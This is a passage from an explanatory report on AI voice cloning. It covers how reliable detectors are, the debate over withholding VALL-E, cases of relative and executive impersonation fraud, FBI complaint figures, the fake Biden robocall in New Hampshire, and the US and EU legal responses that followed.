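Detectors don't need the cooperation of the person who made the clip, but they need to recognise the system that produced it. ElevenLabs says its detector is more than 99% accurate on unmodified clips from its service and over 90% accurate after compression or added echo, with further losses after heavier editing. The detector does not cover other companies' models. Even 99% accuracy can mislead when clones are rare. If one clip in 1,000 is a clone and the detector is wrong 1% of the time in either direction, it will flag about 11 clips in every 1,000, of which about ten are real recordings. Public model weights let detector builders generate as many training examples as they like, but also let forgers practise against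 a detector.

### Was it worth withholding VALL-E?

The best argument for withholding a model is that a release is very hard to undo, as Microsoft found with VibeVoice. Waiting leaves time to build detectors and gives banks time to change their security. It may also discourage people who could use a finished tool but not train one. 姚 (2026), in *莫让人工智能"偷声"击穿社会信任*, a commentary for China's state news agency Xinhua, found cloning software on shopping and resale sites for about ten to several hundred yuan, with a thousand or more sales at some shops. Free software was already available, so convenience clearly matters to many users. Refusing to release a model can also set an example for other companies, although Microsoft itself did not follow the example it set with VALL-E for long.

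Secrecy achieves little when the paper explains how to build the model and competitors sell something similar. For VALL-E, the delay was about seven months for free cloning from three seconds of audio and 18 days for cloning from a few minutes. That small gain has to be weighed against the benefits of release. Doctors in OpenAI's preview of Voice Engine restored the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour, using audio from a video she had made for a school project. Voice Engine was closed to the public at the time, however, so a company can help patients without releasing a model to everyone. Strict consent checks may be a bigger obstacle for patients, because a person who can no longer speak can't read out the sentence that OpenAI now requires.

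Better evidence could narrow the disagreement. Testing the unofficial VALL-E X on the same sentences as VALL-E would show how much quality Microsoft was still withholding in August 2023. If the copy was much worse, the delay was longer than seven months. It would also help to know which tools criminals use. Experts linked the Biden robocall of January 2024 to ElevenLabs, a commercial service, but one case doesn't establish what most criminals use. If most cloned voices in fraud come from such services, stricter checks there could matter more than whether a laboratory publishes its weights. Speechify's change in September 2026 could help show whether modest obstacles deter misuse. If misuse of its voices falls without a matching rise elsewhere, they do, and withholding a model probably does too. If the same people move to open models, neither measure achieves much.

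## How have cloned voices been used for fraud and political deception, and what has the law done?

Fraudsters have used cloned voices to pose as relatives in danger and as executives asking for money transfers. In politics, the best-documented case is a recorded message in a cloned version of President Biden's voice that went to thousands of New Hampshire voters in January 2024. US authorities have responded mainly with laws that don't mention cloning, such as those against wire fraud, identity theft, false caller ID and unwanted robocalls, which play an artificial or recorded voice.

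### Fake relatives and fake executives

One morning in May, a man phoned Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, and told her that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter (Arshad, 2026, *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*). He played what sounded like her daughter in a panic, then cut the audio off. He asked whether anyone was with her, told her not to speak and ordered her out of the house. She followed his instructions for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico from several places. He then sent her to a grocery store to collect her daughter. When Del Mastro couldn't find her there, she called her daughter's phone and learned that her daughter had been at work the whole time.

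Del Mastro is sure that she heard her daughter's voice, but her recognition of it is the only published evidence of cloning, and it is weak. Family-emergency scams are older than voice cloning, and an accomplice can pretend to be the crying relative. Tang and Groh found that even calm listeners sometimes mistake one real speaker for another.

If the voice was a clone, it didn't have to be very good, because the caller needed only a few sentences, which he could prepare in advance, and never let the supposed daughter hold a conversation. That left no chance to ask her open-ended questions, as Barrington and colleagues suggest. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher at the University of Cincinnati, has found that people become less wary when a voice resembles that of someone they know. She recommends that families agree on a code word. Calling the relative's own number also works, and finally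 exposed this fraud, though the caller tried to keep Del Mastro too busy and frightened to do it.

Fake-executive calls target employees who can make payments. On November 5, 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment accusing three men of defrauding companies around the world of about $129 million. According to *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI* (Greig, 2026), the men allegedly posed as a company's chief executive or lawyer, contacted lower-level employees and asked for help with a confidential transaction. In several cases they imitated the chief executive's voice or image on a call. The demand for secrecy gave the employee a reason not to check with colleagues. The alleged victims include a British technology company that lost $11.5 million, a Florida pet food company that lost $5.2 million and a Missouri hospital that lost nearly $5 million.

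Prosecutors have yet to prove any of this in court. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), police arrested two of the men in Spain and one in the United Kingdom between June and September 2026, and extradition requests were pending. The $129 million is the total for the whole scheme, so it doesn't show how much came from the imitated voices. The charges include wire fraud, money laundering and aggravated identity theft, all of which were crimes before voice cloning existed.

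In 2024, Hong Kong police described a more elaborate fraud against the British engineering firm Arup. A finance worker there suspected phishing until he joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. All of them were fake, and he paid out HK$200 million (about $25.6 million).

### What the official figures count

In 2025 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) began tracking complaints that mention AI. The *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) counts 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion reported to the center that year. The table shows five of the categories in which cloned voices could play a part.

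| Type of fraud | Complaints mentioning AI | Losses in those complaints | Share of all losses from that type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Confidence and romance | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.9% |

None of these figures is a count of cloned voices. In investment fraud, by far the largest category, criminals use AI-generated voices of celebrities and executives, but also chatbots that hold thousands of written conversations at once. In business email compromise, someone poses as an executive or business contact to obtain a payment, and may have used AI only to write an email. The employment category includes job applicants who disguise their voices in online interviews, often to get into a company's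 computer network.

The FBI's closest estimate for voice cloning covers family-emergency calls, which it calls "distress" scams. Victims reported losing more than $5 million to them in 2025, but the FBI doesn't say how many of the calls used a cloned voice.

The FBI's totals also depend on what victims believe. According to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*, analysts applied the AI label only when the person complaining mentioned AI. The totals therefore leave out victims who never suspected a clone, but would include a complaint like Del Mastro's even if the crying voice was an accomplice's. The total for all AI-related fraud is probably too low, as the FBI itself suggests for investment scams, but the figure for cloned voices in family emergencies could be too low or too high.

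People aged 60 and over filed 14% of the complaints that mentioned AI but accounted for 39% of the losses. They may have lost more because they had more savings, not because they were easier to fool. A survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance, which Arshad cites, found no difference by age in how often people fell victim to scams of all kinds.

The same survey estimated that scams cost American adults about $68 billion in 2025, more than three times the losses reported to the FBI. Respondents linked 12% of the scams to AI or a deepfake, but this figure too relies on victims recognising the technology, and it covers much more than cloned voices. Figures from security companies require even more caution. McAfee, which sells protection against scams, says three seconds of audio was enough to make a clone with an "85% match" to the speaker, but that doesn't show how often criminals use the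 technology.

### The fake Biden call

The evidence of cloning is much better for the robocalls that preceded New Hampshire's Democratic primary on January 23, 2024. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone companies, obtained the emails and text messages of the people involved. Its *Forfeiture Order* (2024) attributes the calls to Steve Kramer, a political consultant who said he had worked on campaigns in 38 states.

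On Friday, January 19, Kramer asked Voice Broadcasting, a company that delivers recorded messages by phone, to arrange a robocall for Sunday night. On Saturday morning he emailed a script to an acquaintance, a New Orleans street magician who knew how to use AI tools. The magician produced the voice with ElevenLabs' online service and sent back two versions just over an hour later. Kramer's father paid the magician $150. Pindrop, a company that analyses synthetic speech, also concluded that the voice came from ElevenLabs' software. The White House confirmed that Biden had not recorded the message.

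In the recording, the imitation Biden complained that Republicans were trying to draw Democrats into their own primary and called this "a bunch of malarkey". Kramer chose "malarkey" because he considered it Biden's catchphrase. The voice then urged people to "save your vote for the November election", falsely implying that anyone who voted in the January primary could not vote again in November.

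Kramer also falsified the caller ID so that the calls appeared to come from a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who was helping to lead a write-in campaign for Biden because he was not on the ballot. Kramer found the former chair's number in campaign-finance filings. He later told investigators that people in New Hampshire were more likely to answer a call from within the state. On Sunday evening, confused strangers began calling the former chair back, including a woman who wanted her name taken off the list.

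Voice Broadcasting made 9,581 calls to likely Democratic voters that evening, the last at 7:12 p.m. It used equipment and services from Life Corp., a company under the same ownership. Lingo Telecom was the carrier that first put some of the calls on the phone network. The FCC's figure counts calls made, so it doesn't show how many people heard the message or stayed home because of it.

Kramer told the magician that nobody could trace the calls because the number was false, but an industry group that traces robocalls identified Lingo within ten days. Lingo named Life Corp. as its customer, and the trail led from there through Voice Broadcasting to Kramer. The magician went public on February 23, and Kramer accepted responsibility three days later. Kramer said he wanted to bring about AI regulation, and compared himself to someone who gets through airport security to show its flaws. The FCC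 concluded from his careful choice of script, voice and phone number that he meant to deceive voters. Kramer had done ballot-access work in other states for Dean Phillips, one of Biden's rivals, but said the Phillips campaign knew nothing about the calls.

### What the FCC's ruling covers

On February 8, 2024, during the investigation, the FCC issued a declaratory ruling, a statement of how an agency reads existing law. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", and the FCC confirmed that this includes AI-generated voices. Rosenworcel (2024), then the FCC's chairwoman, explained in *Statement of Chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel* that calls using a cloned voice are illegal unless the caller has prior express consent. State attorneys general can sue over violations, and 26 of them had written to support the FCC's reading.

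The ruling still allows calls that use AI voices if the person receiving the call has agreed to them. A pharmacy, for example, can use an AI voice to remind consenting customers about prescriptions. The ruling does not require consent from the person whose voice the software copies.

Many uses of cloned voices fall outside the ruling. The TCPA governs phone calls, so it doesn't cover fake colleagues in an online video meeting, as in the Arup case, or a fake celebrity in a social media advertisement. Callers don't need consent for emergency calls, or for political and other non-commercial robocalls to home landlines if they make no more than three in 30 days, although these robocalls must identify the caller. The law is less clear about someone who speaks live through software that changes their voice, because a real person is saying the words.

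The ruling also carries less weight in court than it did when the FCC issued it. On June 20, 2025, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson Corp.*, a dispute over faxed advertisements, the Supreme Court held that district courts in civil enforcement cases must interpret the TCPA for themselves, with respect for the FCC's interpretation but no obligation to follow it. This may make little difference to recorded messages like the fake Biden call, since a voice generated by software is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word. A court would have more reason to depart from the FCC in a harder case, such as live voice changing.

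### Fines, an acquittal and a lawsuit

In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million for the false caller ID, not for the cloned voice. The Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 prohibits misleading caller ID sent with intent to defraud or cause harm, and it would also have applied if Kramer had hired a human impressionist. The FCC verified 3,000 of the calls, set a penalty of $1,000 for each and doubled the total because the offence was grave. Because the Act requires only intent, the FCC did not have to show that the calls had fooled anyone. It treated the imitation of Biden as part of the evidence for that intent. Kramer never gave a substantive response to the charge. The Justice Department has to sue to collect an unpaid FCC fine.

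The FCC accused Lingo of breaking caller ID rules, under which carriers vouch for the numbers their customers use, and proposed a $2 million penalty. Lingo settled in August 2024 for $1 million and agreed to check its customers more thoroughly. Such checks could stop other deceptive calls, whether or not they use a cloned voice.

New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression, a felony, and for impersonating a candidate, a misdemeanour. On June 13, 2025, a jury acquitted him of all 22 charges. Kramer did not deny arranging the calls, but argued that the primary amounted to a straw poll, because the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned it, and that Biden was not a declared candidate in it. Both arguments depended on the unusual status of that primary, so the verdict is weak evidence of how a jury would treat a similar call before an ordinary election.

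The League of Women Voters, a voting-rights organisation, sued Kramer and the companies in March 2024, together with its New Hampshire branch and three voters. They relied on the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which prohibits intimidating voters, as well as the TCPA and state law. The court refused to dismiss the case, but it declined to ban such calls nationwide immediately, because it found the request too vague and saw no danger of irreparable harm to the plaintiffs in the meantime.

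The plaintiffs later agreed to drop Lingo from the suit. Voice Broadcasting and Life Corp. settled by accepting a court-approved compliance plan to prevent similar robocalls. By October 2025, the claims against Kramer had reached a recommendation on default judgment, which a court can enter against a defendant who doesn't contest a case. The settlements could have more practical effect than a judgment against one consultant, because the companies handle calls for many customers.

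### Laws about the voice itself

Some newer laws protect a person's voice or require disclosure when a voice is artificial. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 1, 2024, lets people sue over unauthorised imitations of their voice, and also covers those who distribute software made primarily to produce them. A California law in force since January 1, 2025, protects performers from vague contracts that let a company replace their work with a digital replica, if neither a lawyer nor a union represented them. A Berlin court ruled in August 2025 that unauthorised voice cloning violates personality rights, according to PPC Land. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires people who use AI to make deepfake audio to disclose that it is artificial, and set August 2, 2026, as the start date for this duty. Disclosure rules can help with advertising and entertainment, where companies have reason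 to comply, but they are unlikely to deter someone willing to commit fraud.
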